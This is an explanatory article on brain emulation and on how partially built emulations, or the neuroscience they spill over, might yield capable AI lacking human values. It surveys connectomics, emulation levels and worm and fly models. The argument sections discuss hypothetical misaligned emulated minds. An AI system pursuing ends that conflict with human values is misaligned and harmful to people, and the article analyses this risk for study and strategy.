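# Risks of partial brain emulation: could building a brain in software step by step produce a misaligned mind?

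## What are whole and partial brain emulations?

Whole brain emulation would copy a particular brain into software closely enough that the software keeps behaving as the brain's owner would over long periods. Nobody has yet done this, even for a worm. Laboratories have so far built partial emulations, which are programs that reproduce only some of a brain's regions, mechanisms or timescales, or reproduce all of them inaccurately. A project to emulate a whole human brain would presumably build many partial emulations along the way, and the worry is that one of them could be capable without having human values.

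Much of the field's vocabulary comes from the roadmap *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008). It borrowed the word "emulation" from computing, where it means mimicking one machine on another by reproducing its low-level functions. In the roadmap's usage, a simulation matches a system's outward results, while an emulation matches the internal causes that produce them. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make one up. A true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there is none.

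### From a brain to a running model

Brains compute with neurons, cells that signal to one another mostly across tiny junctions called synapses. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and, by one count, 170 trillion synapses. The synapse count is uncertain. Zanichelli and colleagues give a range of 100 to 1,000 trillion for the whole brain, and the most precise estimate they report, 164 trillion, covers only the neocortex, the brain's folded outer sheet.

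Copying all this starts with a dead brain. Technicians fix the tissue with chemicals to preserve its structure, cut it into sections some tens of nanometres thick, and image each section with an electron microscope. (A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue in a gel until a light microscope can resolve the synapses.) The procedure destroys the brain, so nobody can rescan it to recover what the first scan missed.

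Software then lines up the images, traces each neuron from one image to the next and marks the synapses. This produces a connectome, a map of the neurons in a brain and the synapses that connect them. At a spacing of 20 nanometres, one millimetre of axon (the fibre that carries a neuron's output) crosses 50,000 images, and one tracing error can join it to the wrong cell. People therefore still check much of the result by hand.

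A connectome is a wiring diagram. To run it as a program, modellers need equations for how each kind of neuron responds to its inputs, and parameters for those equations, such as the strength of each synapse and how readily each cell fires. Electron microscopy captures little of the chemistry that determines these values, so researchers also record the activity of living neurons and adjust the parameters until the model's activity resembles the recordings. Where they have no recordings, they have to infer the parameters from structure alone, which leaves many unconstrained.

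The running model also needs a body or a substitute for one. In the 2008 roadmap, a body simulator turns the brain's motor signals into movement and sends sensations back, while an environment simulator supplies something to sense. Sandberg and Bostrom consider these simulators optional for a short run. Longer runs need them because people deprived of sensation or movement show intellectual and perceptual deficits within days. Some learned control of movement resides in the spinal cord, so an emulation of the brain alone, attached to a generic spinal cord, might spend months of subjective time learning to move again.

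Scanning a brain and modelling it are largely separate problems, and emulation requires solving both. The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and biologists published a map of their connections, called a connectome, in 1986. Yet Schons (2025), in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, describes a digital zoo in which "even the worm can't really crawl". The map doesn't include the rules by which signals travel along the connections.

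The Blue Brain Project, which began modelling rodent cortex in 2005, had the opposite problem. A recent version simulates the electrical behaviour of 4.2 million rat neurons in detail, but the modellers had no wiring diagram to copy. Their software placed connections where the fibres of simulated neurons passed close to one another, then removed some until the connection densities matched measured ones. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that this aims at a brain realistic only "in the statistical sense". Even with good equations, such a model does not copy any particular rat's brain or contain any rat's memories.

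Emulating a brain does not require anyone to understand how it thinks. Sandberg and Bostrom state this as an explicit hypothesis. They propose that a database of the brain's parts, plus the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment, should be enough to produce intelligent behaviour, whether or not the experimenters can explain it. They do allow that some understanding is necessary, to know which data to collect and how to test the result. The main attraction of emulation is that it avoids the need for a theory of intelligence. But this also makes a flawed emulation hard to diagnose, because people who can build a mind without knowing how it works may be unable to tell, from its workings, what is wrong with it.

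### How fine a copy

Modellers must also choose how closely to look. The 2008 roadmap sets out eleven levels of detail, here in groups:

| Level | What the model represents |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Abstract information processing, or brain regions as connected modules |
| 3 | Populations of neurons, by their average activity |
| 4 | Networks of neurons that fire pulses, with synapses that change |
| 5 | The above, plus ion channels, currents and voltages in each neuron |
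| 6–7 | The above, plus concentrations of metabolites, neurotransmitters and proteins, and gene expression |
| 8–9 | The above, plus the states of protein complexes and their places in the cell |
| 10–11 | Single molecules, or quantum interactions in and between them |

In an informal poll at the 2007 Oxford workshop, experts generally estimated that whole brain emulation requires a level of detail between 4 and 6. Two participants hoped that coarser models would be enough, and two others thought that levels 8 to 9 might be necessary at first. The poll doesn't settle the question, and Zanichelli and colleagues still list which biological details matter as unresolved.

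The poll rests on an assumption that the roadmap calls scale separation: at some level of detail, whatever happens below can be summarised without changing what happens above. For example, someone who emulates an old computer can copy its logic operations and ignore the currents in its circuits. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if brains have no such level. Partial emulation might still be feasible, because a model that leaves out some essential fine detail could still do many of the things that a brain does. Capable, brain-derived software might therefore exist even if nobody can ever copy a person.

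### Timescales, and what a frozen emulation can do

A brain changes at several speeds as it works. Over milliseconds, a neuron adds up its inputs and either fires or doesn't. Over tens of milliseconds to seconds, short-term plasticity temporarily strengthens or weakens synapses that have just been active. Over minutes to hours, long-term plasticity makes lasting changes to the strength of synapses, and it underlies much of learning. Over days to weeks, the brain's structure changes as neurons extend and withdraw branches and synapses form and disappear, so the connectome slowly goes out of date. These timescales are approximate, since some structural changes begin within minutes.

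The faster processes, which take up to a few seconds, make up the forward dynamics, the rules for how neurons respond to inputs. The slower ones follow update rules, which describe how neurons and synapses change over minutes to weeks and make learning possible. Forward dynamics are much better understood. Neuroscientists have tested equations for how neurons fire for decades, and short-term plasticity usually adds only one to three variables per synapse. Update rules depend on slower molecular processes, including gene expression and protein synthesis, and are hard even to observe. A destructive scan records the brain at a single moment, so it can't show how a synapse changes over several days. Zanichelli and colleagues judge that neuroscientists still largely can't track such changes reliably.

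An emulation with forward dynamics but no update rules is a frozen emulation. If its forward dynamics were good enough, a frozen emulation of a person could recognise a face or answer a simple question, using what the brain had learned before the scan. It could not form a lasting memory, acquire a skill or adapt to new surroundings, and its behaviour would probably stay plausible for seconds or minutes, not days. Zanichelli and colleagues' definition of a minimal brain emulation is stricter, requiring full plasticity, with connections that grow and vanish. A frozen system can still be capable, as language models are, even though their connections are fixed after training in ordinary use.

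Inaccurate update rules cause a different kind of failure. The emulation may start out very similar to the original but drift away from it as it learns, so early tests would reveal little about its later behavior.

### Neuromorphic AI and de novo AI

*The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) compares three of the conceivable routes to human-level artificial intelligence by how much they take from the brain. People design or train de novo AI without taking anything directly from the brain, as they do with today's language models. Neuromorphic AI borrows working principles or parts from the brain without copying any particular person. Whole brain emulation copies one individual. According to Eth, neuromorphic AI needs more conceptual understanding of how brains work, while emulation needs more knowledge of their details.

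Eth notes that a simulation of a generic human brain falls between neuromorphic AI and whole brain emulation. It would have human components in a human arrangement but nobody's memories. The 2008 roadmap calls the successful version a "species generic brain emulation", which shows the full range of human behaviour and learning capacity. The next stage is individual emulation, in which the copy resembles one brain more than any other and keeps most of that brain's memories and skills. People who know the original can check an individual emulation for changes in character, but this check isn't possible for a generic brain because it has no original.

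Partial emulations do not fit these categories very well. Suppose a project scans one person's cortex, cannot measure half of the parameters, and trains the missing half until the system performs some useful task. The resulting system contains that person's wiring, but much of its behaviour comes from the training. The more of the system that training supplies, the closer it is to neuromorphic AI.

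### Ways of being partial

Sandberg and Bostrom used "partial brain emulation" narrowly, to mean a copy of a subsystem or a small volume of brain, such as a retina. An emulation can also be partial in ways other than missing tissue, and existing models include examples of at least five.

The clearest case of a partial emulation is a model that leaves out regions of the brain. In 2020 a team at the Allen Institute modelled one column of a mouse's visual cortex, about 52,000 of the brain's roughly 70 million neurons. The team surrounded the column with 179,000 simpler neurons so that its edge would not distort its activity, and replaced the eye and the thalamus (a relay for the senses) with mathematical filters.

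Counting neurons can hide an omission of this kind. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model "whole brain" if it includes at least 90 percent of the neurons. In a human, the cerebellum holds about 69 billion neurons and the cerebral cortex about 16 billion, which leaves fewer than one billion for everything else. A model of only the cortex and cerebellum would easily meet the 90 percent threshold, but it would lack the hypothalamus and brainstem, which supply innate drives such as hunger and thirst.

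A partial emulation can also copy nearly all of a simpler species' brain. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of more than 127,000 of the roughly 140,000 neurons in a fruit fly's brain, and checked it against the circuits that real flies use for feeding and grooming. The model is only a partial step towards a human emulation because it lacks everything that human brains have and fly brains don't.

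A model can also match the human brain in scale but, because its detail is coarse, be wrong almost everywhere in the particulars. Jianfeng Feng's group at Fudan University has run a model with 86 billion neurons, each represented as a point with no internal structure. An MRI scan of Feng's own brain, at a resolution of three millimetres, guided the wiring. An average cube of brain that size holds about two million neurons, so the scan could show which cubes tend to connect but not which individual neurons do.

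An emulation can reproduce a brain's wiring exactly and still leave out its chemistry. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons in the worm's head and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of them. The signals often differed from predictions based on the connectome, because neurons also release molecules that act on cells they share no synapse with. Many of these molecules are neuropeptides, small signalling proteins whose effects can last from seconds to hours. Zanichelli and colleagues found no worm model that includes them. In humans the neuropeptide oxytocin influences the bond between mothers and newborns, so leaving out neuropeptides could affect what an emulated person cares about as well as how the person moves.

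A model can also be good for only a short time. Quilee Simeon and colleagues trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the networks could predict the worms' brain activity for about 20 seconds. Extrapolating from how the error fell as data grew, it would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms to predict 180 time steps, or about two minutes. (These networks learned from activity and did not copy the wiring, so by the strict definition they are simulations. But the limit on duration applies to emulations too.)

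Finally, training can fill the gaps that measurement leaves. BAAIWorm, a 2024 worm model, includes 136 of the worm's 300 neurons. Its builders checked the models of five neurons against electrical recordings and assigned parameters to the others by functional group. They set the properties of the synapses without measuring them, using an optimisation procedure to search for values that made the whole network's activity resemble real recordings. Many different settings of a neural model produce similar activity, so this procedure can match the recordings with the wrong values. A close match on the data used for fitting is then weak evidence about how the model will behave in other conditions.

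Most real models are partial in several of these ways at once. BAAIWorm leaves out more than half of a worm's neurons and all of its neuropeptides, and it cannot learn.

### Inaccurate, unstable and misaligned

An emulation can fail in ways that call for different responses. It is inaccurate if its activity, behaviour or change over time differs from that of the brain it copies, and its fidelity is how closely the two match. Brains are noisy and probably chaotic, so even two perfect copies of one person would soon diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom require only that an emulation stay within the range of what the original might have done. Many inaccuracies beyond that range would be harmless, such as a poorer sense of smell.

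An emulation is unstable when its neural activity dies away or runs out of control. Schons reports that present neuron models "can spiral into chaos without intervention". This is a serious engineering problem but, on its own, a fairly safe one, because a human-scale model stuck in something like a permanent seizure would not be pursuing any goal.

A system is misaligned if it pursues ends that conflict with what people value, whether or not it is competent at pursuing them. An accurate emulation can be misaligned, since a flawless emulation of a cruel person would be cruel. Eth therefore expects emulations to have human values only to the extent that the person scanned has them. Fixing an emulation's other faults does not necessarily correct misalignment either. Damping down runaway activity makes a model more stable and perhaps more capable, but does not necessarily improve its aims. An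 emulation that could still plan and act, but had lost what made the person scanned care about others, would be inaccurate and misaligned even though it looked stable.

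## Why expect partial emulations first, and why fear them more than complete ones?

A faithful emulation of a kind and sensible person would have that person's values without anyone having to specify them, so many people who worried about AI hoped that emulation would arrive before other kinds of human-level AI. In an informal poll of workshop participants at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI, the vast majority thought emulation would be a safer route to human-level AI (Salamon 2011, *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*).

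Part of the attraction of emulations was their speed. In the undated talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Salamon imagines an arms race in which the leading project is four years ahead. If its emulations think a thousand times faster than people, that lead gives them 4,000 subjective years to work out how to build more powerful AI safely.

All this depends on the emulation being close to complete. A partial emulation might think just as fast, but nobody could count on it to care about what the scanned person cared about.

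### The argument in steps

An online essay from 2026 makes the case that a project aiming at whole brain emulation would do harm on the way there. Its reasoning comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. The brain's mechanisms differ greatly in how hard they are to measure and model.
2. Researchers will therefore learn to emulate them piecemeal, over many years.
3. Some of the pieces are enough to produce useful capability without the rest.
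4. Human values depend on nearly all of the pieces.
5. So there will be a long stretch in which capability is available and human values are not.

Some parts of the brain are harder to emulate than others. Regions differ in how deep they lie, and cell types differ in how common they are. Methods that image a whole brain usually can't resolve single cells or follow fast signals, and methods that can do so usually cover very little tissue.

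Emulation research is advancing piecemeal, though it didn't have to. A project could instead spend 95 percent of its time building a scanner, have no data until then, and suddenly get everything. According to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, a few hundred researchers in scattered academic laboratories are working on the recording, the wiring and the modelling. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes a study that gauged progress in five species of increasing complexity, from worms to humans. Work on any one species or task can get a long way while the rest lags behind.

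Much of a brain's capability may come from a few general mechanisms. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, thinks that the cortex runs roughly the same learning algorithm throughout. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023), he argues that people working towards emulation would understand the brain's learning algorithms well enough to build other brain-like AI, and that somebody would presumably build it before the emulation was ready.

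Byrnes thinks the dangerous knowledge is how a brain works out something new, not what it already knows. Language models are already very good at applying existing knowledge, so a frozen emulation would add little. The 2026 essay contains a similar guess, that an emulated person who stayed accurate for one minute would be about as useful as a modern language model. If this is right, dangerous capability depends partly on the update rules, which are among the hardest pieces to measure. It would therefore also arrive late, which somewhat weakens the argument.

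Reproducing human values may require emulating many more parts of the brain than reproducing learning does. Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem (mainly the cortex, striatum and cerebellum) and a steering subsystem (mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem), which supplies innate drives. Byrnes describes the steering subsystem as a few thousand groups of neurons that each do something different, such as tracking loneliness. Laboratories carefully characterise about ten of these groups a year, so at that pace cataloguing them all would take centuries. Someone who wanted only the learning algorithm could ignore most of these groups.

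Even so, the claim that values need *nearly all* the pieces has less support than the other premises. The essay's examples of missing mechanisms that would make an emulation unsafe are imagined, and its author admits that they are somewhat fanciful and that real cases of brain abnormality would be better evidence. Eth, however, notes that brains tolerate small disturbances, so an emulation with minor mistakes might still be safe.

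The conclusion also depends on how much harder some mechanisms are to model than others. Suppose modellers master each mechanism *i* at time *t<sub>i</sub>*. Capability arrives once they have mastered every mechanism in some sufficient set *C*, which happens at the largest *t<sub>i</sub>* in *C*. Human values arrive at the largest *t<sub>i</sub>* in *V*, the set of mechanisms those values require. If *V* contains everything in *C*, capability can't arrive later than values, but it might arrive only a month earlier. A long dangerous period requires some mechanisms in *V* to be much harder to model than anything in *C*.

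A further asymmetry between capability and values probably supports the argument more than any count of mechanisms. Eth points out that people building neuromorphic AI can work around a gap in their knowledge of the brain by using a different algorithm that does the same general job. Many different sets *C* would therefore be enough for capability, and only the earliest one matters. Human values don't allow this freedom, or at least nobody knows how much they allow. An engineer can easily check whether a substitute makes the system better at a task, but it is much harder to check whether the system still cares about the same things.

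### Two routes to harm

A partial emulation could itself be a harmful misaligned agent, but only if it can plan and act and somebody runs it with enough freedom to do damage. *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019) summarises a workshop at which Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of two organisations concerned with existential risk, suggested that there might be an "uncanny valley" of highly capable emulations that aren't quite human. He also asked whether giving up part of an emulation's humanity might bring some other advantage. If it did, developers would have a reason to stop at an incomplete emulation, or go back to one, even after they knew how to build a more complete one.

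A partial emulation could also do harm by helping others to build a misaligned AI, even if the emulation isn't itself a mind. The 2026 essay uses "partial brain emulation" very broadly, to include an accurate long-term model of a single neuron and even the methods and tools for making such models. AI developers could make many copies of such a component, combine them with their own software and train the result on whatever task they liked. This spillover could happen even if the emulation researchers never ran anything more complicated than a patch of cortex.

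A project can reduce the danger from the emulation itself by testing it, running it slowly or keeping it off the internet. But these precautions don't stop others from using a learning rule once it has been published in a journal. To prevent this spillover, the project would have to keep its knowledge secret, perhaps for decades.

The two routes also depend on different facts about capability. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* argues that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI for cognitive work. If so, stronger agents would already exist by the time anyone built a misaligned partial emulation. Spillover depends less on this, because a developer could put one useful mechanism from the brain into a purpose-built AI and discard the rest. But developers would have nothing to take if they had already found equivalents of everything useful in the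 brain.

The essay argues that hoping emulations will rescue humanity from dangerous AI only makes sense if an emulated person would have some important ability that existing AI lacks. But then researchers must have put that ability into a computer before they finished the emulation, and other people could have taken it. It is therefore hard to believe both that an emulation would change the outcome and that it would contain nothing worth taking. This argument is weaker against people who want emulation for other reasons, such as medicine or reviving the preserved dead, because they can consistently say that AI developers have little left to learn from brains.

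According to the essay, AI has gained little from neuroscience so far because brain emulation hasn't got very far. That may be true, but we would see the same record if AI developers had little to learn from brains, so history is little help here.

### From the 2011 workshop to the 5 to 95 percent claim

The worry about order dates back to at least 2011, when the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, held a two-day strategy workshop after that year's Singularity Summit. Its report concluded that neuromorphic AI would probably come before whole brain emulation. The report put the chance of a good outcome at only about 14 percent if de novo AI came first, but the participants still advised against speeding up emulation, chiefly because they expected that doing so would bring dangerous AI sooner.

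In her talk, Salamon traced the worry to the three main inputs to emulation: computer hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience. Progress in any of them also speeds up brain-like AI, so anyone who wants emulation to come first must find research that speeds up emulation more than brain-like AI. Salamon said she was more uncertain about this than about any other part of the plan.

In a 2014 article for The Conversation, the philosopher Nick Bostrom accepted that a sufficiently accurate emulation could keep a person's beliefs, desires and personality. But he thought a cruder technology would likely come first and produce "a distorted human-ish mind", and that even before then, the research would probably spill over into neuromorphic AI. These outcomes correspond to two dangers of partial emulation, that it is itself misaligned and that it helps others build misaligned AI.

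Bostrom disliked neuromorphic AI because its builders could succeed by borrowing parts from the brain without understanding them. People who work out the principles of intelligence for themselves are more likely to understand what they have built. He wanted the builders of the first human-level AI to be able to prove theorems about how it would behave. This argument applies to copying in general, and whole brain emulation is an exception only because a complete copy includes the original brain's values.

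In 2017, Eth graphed this trade-off by plotting an AI's expected safety against its similarity to the human brain. The curve is J-shaped. Safety falls at first because more brain-like AI is messier, and so harder to align with any chosen set of values. It rises steeply very close to the human brain, where the system starts to contain human values of its own. De novo AI is at the left of the curve, neuromorphic AI is near the bottom, and whole brain emulation is at the top right.

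Eth based the J-curve on judgement, with no measurements of safety to plot, and similarity to a brain isn't really one quantity. A model with perfect wiring but no neuropeptides and a coarse model with a realistic hypothalamus resemble a brain in different ways, and we can't tell from the graph which is safer. The graph also doesn't show how close to the right-hand edge the curve turns upwards, which a team with an almost complete emulation would need to know.

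People also disagree about how desirable complete emulation would be. According to Eth, Bostrom's main argument for preferring de novo AI was that it will eventually be more powerful than any emulation. Humanity would therefore have to face its arrival at some point, and developing emulation first would add another dangerous transition. Eth replies that the transition to de novo AI is the bigger risk, and that fast-thinking emulations of intelligent, ethical people would handle it better than the rest of us.

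The 2026 essay claims that solving approximately everything about whole brain emulation would be great, but that solving between 5 and 95 percent of the problems would be quite bad, and worse than not having started. A project that makes serious progress is much more likely to end up in that range than to finish. Nobody has a list of the problems from which to calculate a percentage, so 5 and 95 percent are best read as "a little way in" and "very nearly finished".

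Eth's curve and the essay's are similar in shape, but they support different advice. Eth compares kinds of AI that might come first, and favours speeding up emulation if that doesn't make neuromorphic AI more likely to come first. The essay describes stages that a project has to go through, and its author doesn't see a practical way to avoid the middle ones.

Suppose a project has a probability *p* of finishing and bringing a benefit *B*, but spreads enough dangerous knowledge along the way to cause a loss *L*. Finishing doesn't undo the loss, so the project is worthwhile only if *pB* is greater than *L*. A hard project has a small *p*, so *B* must be much larger than *L*. The essay doesn't estimate these quantities, but it describes a case in which its conclusion would fail. If another group had already worked out the brain's dangerous algorithms but hadn't yet turned them into a powerful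 AI, an emulation project would reveal little new dangerous knowledge. *L* would then be close to zero, and racing to finish an emulation might make sense.

### Could a project copy a brain without understanding it?

One proposal would avoid partial emulations by copying the whole brain without extracting principles from it or modeling small parts. The project would scan everything, run the result, and close down without publishing if the result didn't work. It might succeed with a hypothetical scanner that recorded every atom in a brain and a computer that could simulate them all.

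The economist Robin Hanson makes a serious case, quoted at length in Byrnes (2023), *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, that copying a brain needs much less understanding than people assume. He argues that brains evolved to process signals reliably, so the parts of a cell that carry signals should be fairly well insulated from everything else inside it. Artificial ears already work, he says, because engineers could reproduce the signals and ignore the rest. He concludes that if engineers can do this for each kind of brain cell, they can do it for a brain.

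Byrnes would like this to be true. He imagines an unreadable file that perfectly simulates one smart and nice adult and does nothing else. Anyone who changed parts of it at random would mostly break it. If the software had sensibly labelled parts, people would be tempted to give the cortex ten times as many neurons, or replace the innate drives with a drive to maximise a share price. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, also suggest it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, although they call this prediction weaker and more dependent on the scenario. Their reason, unlike Byrnes's, is that scanning early would increase the number of emulations at the start.

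The essay's answer is that anyone who can copy a whole brain can copy a piece of cortex. The tools for making a dangerous partial emulation would therefore exist well before a complete emulation, whatever the project chose to do with them. News that something works also tends to spread, as do the people who made it work. This seems right about the tools, but it is less clear that the piece of cortex would be dangerous. Even a patch with working update rules, let alone a frozen one, needs suitable inputs, much more tissue and a training method before it does anything useful. The essay predicts that AI developers would be good at supplying these, which is plausible, but nobody has shown it with brain tissue.

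Byrnes doubts that copying a brain without understanding it could work. He says that even the fastest modern computer can't run Pong, a very simple video game from 1972, in real time if it has to simulate a chip transistor by transistor. To run the game quickly, you have to know the logic that the transistors carry out and program that instead. The comparison is a bit unfair to people who hope to copy a brain, because they are counting on scale separation and don't propose to simulate it at the finest possible level. But they still need to know what they can safely leave out, and that requires a good deal of understanding.

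Examples from biology show the same difficulty. When a mother rat suckles her young, neurons in her hypothalamus release oxytocin in synchronised pulses every few minutes, which makes the milk flow. These neurons are unusually easy to study, and researchers knew exactly what behaviour they wanted to explain, but it still took decades to reproduce the pulses in a model built from the properties of single cells. The model, published in 2008, includes chemicals that the neurons release from their dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals.

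Another example is how animals learn to avoid a food that made them sick hours earlier. A new taste starts two molecular processes in cells of the insular cortex. One winds down after about three hours and the other after about eight. Someone who recorded those cells for only a few minutes at a time could not explain their behaviour. In each case the modeller needs to know what the system is supposed to do, at least to notice when the model fails to do it. Randal Koene, who founded the Carboncopies Foundation to promote emulation, now holds a similar view. He said in an interview that you need a fairly good understanding of how a human hippocampus works to check that a model works like one.

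Machine learning might get around this. A commenter on Byrnes's post proposed filming mice in a laboratory full of cameras and sensors, then training an artificial neural network until a simulated mouse behaves just like the real ones, which wouldn't strictly require any neuroscience. Byrnes replied to a similar plan for humans that recordings can't capture a memory the person never recalls while the equipment is running, and that they would miss most of the activity in deep, hard-to-reach regions involved in motivation. A system trained this way could become very capable and still be a partial emulation, with most of the missing parts in the regions where one would look for human values.

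A more modest version of the copying proposal would collect scans first and leave the neuron models, especially the update rules, until last. Better neuron models would help people build neuromorphic AI, while better scans alone might not. With this order, capability and human values would arrive close together, because both need the neuron models. But a project that scans before it has good models doesn't know what to look for, and may find later that it missed something essential. It also can't stop other laboratories from working on neurons in the meantime.

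### Is neuromorphic AI really easier than emulation?

The spillover argument would be much weaker if neuromorphic AI were as hard to build as a whole brain emulation. A reader of the 2011 workshop's report raised this doubt soon after it came out. The reader agreed that models of single neurons would certainly come before whole brain emulation, but said that a good model of a neuron is still far from an intelligent system. Getting from neurons to neuromorphic AI, the reader argued, might be about as hard as getting from transistors to ordinary AI, which had taken many decades and was far from finished at the time.

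Another reader replied that the comparison is misleading because evolution optimised neurons for building intelligence, while nobody optimised transistors for that. A researcher with good neuron models can also use the brain as a working example of how to put them together, and some of its subsystems are much simpler than the whole.

Koene and Sandberg were closer to the doubter's view at the 2019 workshop. In Wiley's summary, they concluded that emulation research won't necessarily do much for AI. Wiley gives a reason similar to Eth's: an emulation project mostly needs the details of neurons, while AI developers would mostly want the algorithms. This is hard to reconcile with Byrnes's view that nobody will finish an emulation without learning the algorithms. If Byrnes is right, spillover into AI is hard to avoid, but emulation is also further away. On Koene and Sandberg's view, a project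 could get quite far without giving AI developers much they could use.

AI progress since 2011 supports part of each side. Today's language models use artificial neurons far simpler than real ones, and they learned most of their abilities from text. So a few ideas loosely borrowed from the brain, with enough computing power and data, can produce very capable systems without accurate neurons or anything like a hypothalamus. That is good evidence that capability doesn't require most of the brain's parts, but it is also a reason to doubt that AI developers are waiting for emulation researchers to supply the missing ones.

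## How closely do today's emulations match real brains?

No model of any animal yet meets the minimum that Zanichelli and colleagues set for calling something a brain emulation. The best results come from the fruit fly, where models built on the real wiring diagram correctly predict what many neurons do when a fly tastes sugar or sees something move. Tasting sugar and seeing motion are small parts of what a fly does. Models of mouse and human brains match much less, and they often match an average over many cells.

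### What counts as a minimal emulation

The minimum has seven requirements. A model needs a complete, verified connectome and must cover the neurons of roughly the whole body. It needs diverse cell types, possibly including some that aren't neurons. Each simulated neuron must have several compartments, because a signal changes as it travels along a real neuron's branches. Several systems of neuromodulators (chemicals such as dopamine that change how neurons respond) must interact, with feedback. The model must resolve events lasting microseconds or less. It also needs the full plasticity that makes learning possible, so an emulation without it would not qualify, however well it reproduced a few seconds of activity. Schons uses a very similar list but accepts millisecond resolution and adds a virtual body.

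A model could meet all seven requirements and still resemble a real brain poorly, because Zanichelli and colleagues treat accuracy as a separate question. When they scored existing models from 0 to 3 on ten dimensions, none scored highly on all of them, and some features were missing from every model. But the list is a judgement about which details matter, so a model that falls short on it could still be useful or harmful.

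Researchers have much more to work with in some animals than in others. The recording figures here are Schons's, from 2025:

| Animal | Neurons | Most neurons recorded at once, cell by cell | Wiring diagram | What models reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300 | 50% | Complete | Crawling towards a chemical |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | 80% | Imaged, still being checked in 2025 | Holding position in moving water |
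| Fruit fly | 140,000 (brain) | 1% | Complete | Circuits for feeding, grooming and seeing motion |
| Mouse | 70 million | 2% | About 0.2% of the brain | Responses of a patch of cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | About 0% | Less than 0.0001% of the brain | Average activity of brain regions |

The best models are of the fly. Nobody has recorded more than a small fraction of its neurons at once, but researchers have a complete wiring diagram and genetic tools for switching particular types of neuron on and off.

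### The worm, forty years after its connectome

The 1986 connectome hasn't been enough to produce a convincing digital worm, partly because it is incomplete. It lists about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical contacts between cells, but researchers assembled it from parts of five different worms. Later maps show that 40 to 50 percent of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age. The 1986 map also doesn't record the strength of each synapse.

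Measuring the missing values is unusually hard in worms. To record a neuron's voltage precisely, researchers have to cut through the worm's tough outer layer and hold the animal still, and they can study only one or a few cells at a time. Most worm neurons signal through small, graded changes in voltage rather than pulses, and these changes are hard to detect with the available optical sensors. Imaging many neurons at once in a crawling worm is no easier, because its head swings by nearly twice its own width every second. Asimov Press therefore attributes the poor record of worm emulation to the difficulty of collecting data, and points out that computers from the 1980s were fast enough to run 300 simple neurons. That seems a fair reply to people who think the worm proves emulation impossible, but it doesn't show how good a worm model would be if the data existed.

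OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, had to borrow many of its parameter values from other species. In its main version, signals go from the simulated neurons to the body but not back. BAAIWorm added signals from the body to the neurons in 2024. Its body has 96 muscles, and its neurons have 14 kinds of ion channel. The simulated worm zigzags towards a source of chemicals much as a real one does. When the modellers deleted its synapses or gap junctions, it moved forward less well, so the network contributes to the crawling.

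The neural match is rougher. BAAIWorm's builders compared how strongly the activity of each pair of neurons was correlated in the model and in recordings. The mean squared error was 0.076, or a typical error of about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. They had tuned the synapses to produce realistic activity, so even this match partly reflects fitting. The zigzag is the only behaviour the model reproduces.

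A model of a zebrafish circuit did better with far less tuning. In one larva, Vishwanathan and colleagues (2024) mapped about 3,000 neurons and 75,000 synapses in a brainstem circuit that helps hold the eyes still. They used synapse counts to set the connection strengths in a simple linear model, which correctly predicted how strongly each population of neurons would respond to eye position in 20 other fish. At least in this circuit, the wiring seems to determine much of the function.

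### What the fly models get right

The fly connectome that most modellers use dates from 2024. It covers the brain of one female fly, with more than 50 million synapses, and checking the automatic tracing took 33 person-years.

Shiu and colleagues turned a wiring diagram of the fly brain into a running model with only one adjustable number. Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs, gradually leaks charge, and fires when it reaches a threshold. The number of synapses between two neurons sets the strength of their connection. Whether a neuron excites or inhibits others depends on which neurotransmitter a machine-learning model predicts it releases. The adjustable number scales the strength of every connection. The team chose its value so that when sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, a motor neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts fired at about 80 percent of its maximum rate.

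The team then compared the model with living flies, recording from some neurons and silencing or activating others. Of 164 predictions, 91 percent were correct. One new prediction was that a little-studied group of taste neurons inhibits feeding. This is probably the best evidence so far that modellers can predict a lot from a wiring diagram, because the team tuned only one number, using a single neuron, and that number couldn't have encoded all those answers.

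The 91 percent figure applies only to two circuits that biologists had already studied closely, not to the fly's behaviour in general. The model's neurons are silent until something stimulates them, while a real brain is always active. The model also leaves out gap junctions, treats neurons that release dopamine or serotonin as ordinary excitatory ones, doesn't learn, and has no body. Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, report that nobody had yet simulated a whole fly brain with every neuron active at its natural resting level.

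Lappalainen and colleagues, also in 2024, trained a model on a task to find values that the wiring didn't supply. The model covers about 45,000 neurons in the fly's visual system. Because this system consists of repeating columns, they could extend a detailed map of a small region to 721 columns. Neurons of the same type share their settings, which leaves just 735 unknown parameters, according to the researchers' post on the blog Machine Learning for Science (2024). They trained these parameters on clips from an animated film until the model could estimate the direction and speed of movement at each point in the scene.

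The training rewarded only correct answers about motion, but the simulated T4 and T5 cells still came to prefer particular directions of movement, as the real cells do. The results depended heavily on the correct wiring and on knowing which synapses excite and which inhibit. So a connectome can narrow the possible solutions enough that training finds one close to the biological one. But vision is a favourable case, because the researchers already had a good idea of what the circuit was for. According to The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*, most published connectome models have predicted simple functions that neuroscientists already understood.

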